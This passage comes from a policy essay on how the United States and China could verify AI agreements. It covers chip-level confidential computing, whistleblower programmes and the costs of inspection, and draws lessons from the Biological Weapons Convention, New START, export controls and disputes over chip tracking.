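The most detailed evidence would come from the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets it run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result to prove which program produced it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. But such protections have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing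 four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Trials and forecasts

At least one practical trial has taken place. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a test by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party could inspect the code beforehand, but none could see the others' private data. A developer wants to protect its model, and a tester may want to keep its questions secret because they concern biological weapons or because the developer could prepare for them. Harack thinks such tests could run at scale today for commercial models.

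He doubts that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The trial's participants came from friendly countries and had good reason to make it work, so the trial is evidence that the procedure is practical, but not that it would be safe between enemies.

For more sensitive work, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both states guard. While a developer trains a model, its chips would produce digital fingerprints of the model, data and code. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the original, but does not reveal what the original contains. The developer would later bring its files to the centre, where computers would check that they match the fingerprints and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the building.

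Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) set out this scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately took a pessimistic view, assuming that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work too. They still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that a state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

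The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both, and neither is a test of a working system. Serious work on verification had barely begun when they appeared. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, about the price of 137 H100 chips.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People working on a forbidden AI project might reveal it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 per cent. For a project of 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Fewer people will also need to know about a project as AI systems do more of the engineering.

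Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask employees only questions within an agreed scope, and meet them regularly and in person so that a government can't easily silence them. They think such programmes are simple enough to start soon, but are unsure how well they would work. An engineer in a secret Chinese or American military laboratory would risk a long prison sentence by answering honestly, so both governments would have to promise not to punish people for answers they would normally treat as espionage.

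The United States is considering rewards for people who report chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. That bill would help enforce American law, but an agreement with China would need a programme that also protects people who report American breaches.

### When inspection helps the inspector too much

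States have seldom accepted the access that these methods require. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections can expose military vulnerabilities as well as cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. On this account, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

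Coe and Vaynman's cases include three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did this because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which each country could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that the other side could monitor on its own.

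A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict at a data centre. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 10 to the state that owns the site. Cheating is worth 30 if nobody notices and nothing if inspectors catch it. The state will comply only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds, and it will sign only if the harm from the information it gives away is less than 10.

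| Access | Chance of catching a breach | Cost to the owner of what the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 20% | 0 |
| Counting chips and reading power meters | 50% | 4 |
| Full access to computers and records | 90% | 15 |

None of these three would make an agreement possible, because the first two catch too few breaches and the owner would refuse the third. A sealed device that caught 75 per cent of breaches at a cost of 5 would make one possible, which is the main reason to develop such devices.

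Inspections of a real data centre become riskier for the host country as inspectors get more access. An American who counts the chips at a Chinese site learns how much compute China has. One who studies the cooling and electrical systems learns which equipment to sabotage in a war. Reading the records might reveal the customers, the training methods and the model itself. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can't take a missile home, an AI inspector could leave with the whole product by copying a model's weights.

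AI also has an advantage over missiles when it comes to verification. Harack points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas engineers can write a testing program that keeps only its result and that both states can check line by line beforehand. If the protected computers work, the conflict between detection and security largely disappears for the records, but not for what people see when they visit the building. States may also be more open about where their computers are than about how they use them. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack.

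### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built a secret biological weapons programme, which a defector described in 1989.

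Ten years before that defection, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a weapons accident, but foreign scientists could not examine the site, and some of them found the official story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. A government with a forbidden AI project would have a similar reason to lie about an accident, so a channel for reporting incidents is likely to be least reliable for the most serious breaches.

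Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, since a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment. Mistrust also contributed to the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in it who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Visits to American sites might have weakened that belief.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the system would fail to catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets.

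### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had far stronger checks. It took effect in 2011 and gave each side seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. They also exchanged data and notifications.

Even so, the United States and Russia disagreed about what the inspections proved. The United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted towards the limits. According to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, Moscow did not accept the conversion of 56 launchers and 41 bombers as legitimate. An agreement to disable an AI model or a group of chips could raise the same dispute over whether the owner might reverse the change.

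Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed its sites. TASS's *FACTBOX*, also from Russian state media, says that Western sanctions had made Russian inspections in America impossible through flight bans, payment problems and visa problems in transit countries. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from travelling.

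President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. In his speech he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine strike them, which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. The travel problems may have been partly an excuse, since governments can exempt inspectors from sanctions if both want the visits. But sanctions made that excuse possible, and a future AI agreement would need those exemptions from the start.

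Without inspections, the United States and Russia could still count each other's missile silos from space but could not easily check how many warheads a missile carried. In a January 2025 report, the US State Department could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, although Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that President Trump called the treaty a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated". He wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to join until the United States and Russia have cut their much larger arsenals. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no replacement and no dialogue. *Russian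 Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that the three countries' leaders agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A shared statement does not replace the treaty's limits and inspections.

New START ended even though Washington and Moscow had tested verification tools and 15 years of experience with the treaty, which weakens the claim that better verification would be enough for an AI agreement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a newsletter post by Amodo, calls for government support for AI verification tools and argues that they would let both countries slow AI development without naive trust. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) suggests asking why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they agree.

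Detecting a breach also has to lead to a response. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect negotiations. New START only partly fits this criticism. The United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty in January 2023 and stopped sharing some of its own data later that year, but neither step restored inspections.

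### How sanctions make verification harder

A company that bought smuggled chips won't voluntarily enter them in a register, because that would admit the purchase and could lead American prosecutors to the seller. On some estimates, smuggled chips may be a large part of China's compute, so a register without them would be badly incomplete. The two governments could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, but Congress would probably see that as rewarding smuggling.

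Inspections would have a similar effect. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might recognise a banned server and report its serial number to the Commerce Department. Export controls therefore make open inspections riskier for China, even when the site would comply with a safety agreement. The parties could bar inspectors from using their findings for export enforcement, but China would have to trust the United States to obey that rule.

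Restrictions on rented chips may also make computing harder to monitor. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, the hardware is in a third country and its owner keeps customer records. If the November rule moves the same work to data centres in China that use Chinese-made chips, foreign monitors will know less about it.

The growth of a separate Chinese chip industry also makes verification technically harder. If both countries used the same chips, specialists could examine one design together and repeat each other's computations on identical machines. An American inspector has no reason to trust security features that Huawei designed, and a Chinese inspector may equally distrust Nvidia's. Imitating an unfamiliar AI chip in software would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. Inspectors could instead ask the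 developer to convert its program to run on the inspectors' hardware, which is slower but possible.

Another approach, described by Baker and colleagues, uses separate monitoring devices that both states could design, examine and build to the same pattern. Export law would complicate even this. An American-made device for a data centre belonging to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, would probably need a licence. China could refuse a device that arrived without its technical drawings, and those might need a licence too.

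### The dispute over tracking chips

China has objected to chips that could report to a foreign government. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that the US government had recently decided to let the company sell in China again. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in chips, and that American experts had said Nvidia could already locate its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and argued that such features would help hackers.

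Nobody has published evidence that the H20 had a hidden switch, and Chinese officials had a commercial reason to raise doubts because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. But their suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. A government that learns of this will struggle to believe that the next tracker is there only to support a safety agreement.

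US legislation has since moved closer to requiring chip tracking. In March 2026, a House committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0. Its sponsors said it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version did not force companies to install location trackers or remote shut-off mechanisms.

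By November the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The Chip Security Act would now direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of exported advanced chips. It is not yet law as of early December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

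Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia said that same week that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The chip industry had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Chip-tracking technology could become useful for a joint agreement, since someone will already have paid to develop it and found its faults. But the current American plans would track chips sent abroad and report to Washington, which gives China no information about American data centres. A version that China might accept would cover both countries' chips, let both states or a neutral body see the same records, and have no means of disabling the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a related design, in which a state approves the use of its own chips and its rival can observe the approvals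 but not veto them. This would still show the rival where the chips are, but it would prevent an American president from disabling China's AI industry during a crisis.

### Commitments that need little inspection

Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
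|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the danger of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the danger of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

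In November, Scott Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That understanding belongs in the last row. The United States and China could publish more precise promises about human involvement, but neither could expect to inspect the other's weapons.

Exchanging methods for testing models is much easier, because the recipient can run a test and see whether it works. Warnings about incidents need no inspectors either. A government could not prove that the other had reported every incident, but it could ask for an explanation if it found an unreported intrusion in its own networks.

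Governments could also declare their largest data centres and give notice before building new ones, and other states could check both by satellite. These declarations would reveal little that foreign intelligence agencies do not already suspect. Baker and colleagues regard information about who owns compute as much less sensitive than information about how the owners use it.

Promises about published models are also fairly easy to check. If each country agreed to test its models for certain dangers before release and publish the results, the other could repeat the tests afterwards. This would be simplest for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese testers would need special access from American companies whose models are closed to users in China. Repeating a test confirms what a model can do, but not that the developer ran the test before release. CADE's *Toward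 trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that lists proof of proper safety testing as one aim of verification. Inspectors would need dated records to establish that.

Until verification tools improve, a limit on training would depend heavily on trust. In the meantime, the two governments could fit monitoring devices to a small data centre in each country that does no secret or commercial work, and each could invite the other's engineers to try to defeat the devices. The governments would have to license the equipment and let the engineers travel, but even a failed trial would not reveal either side's models or military secrets.
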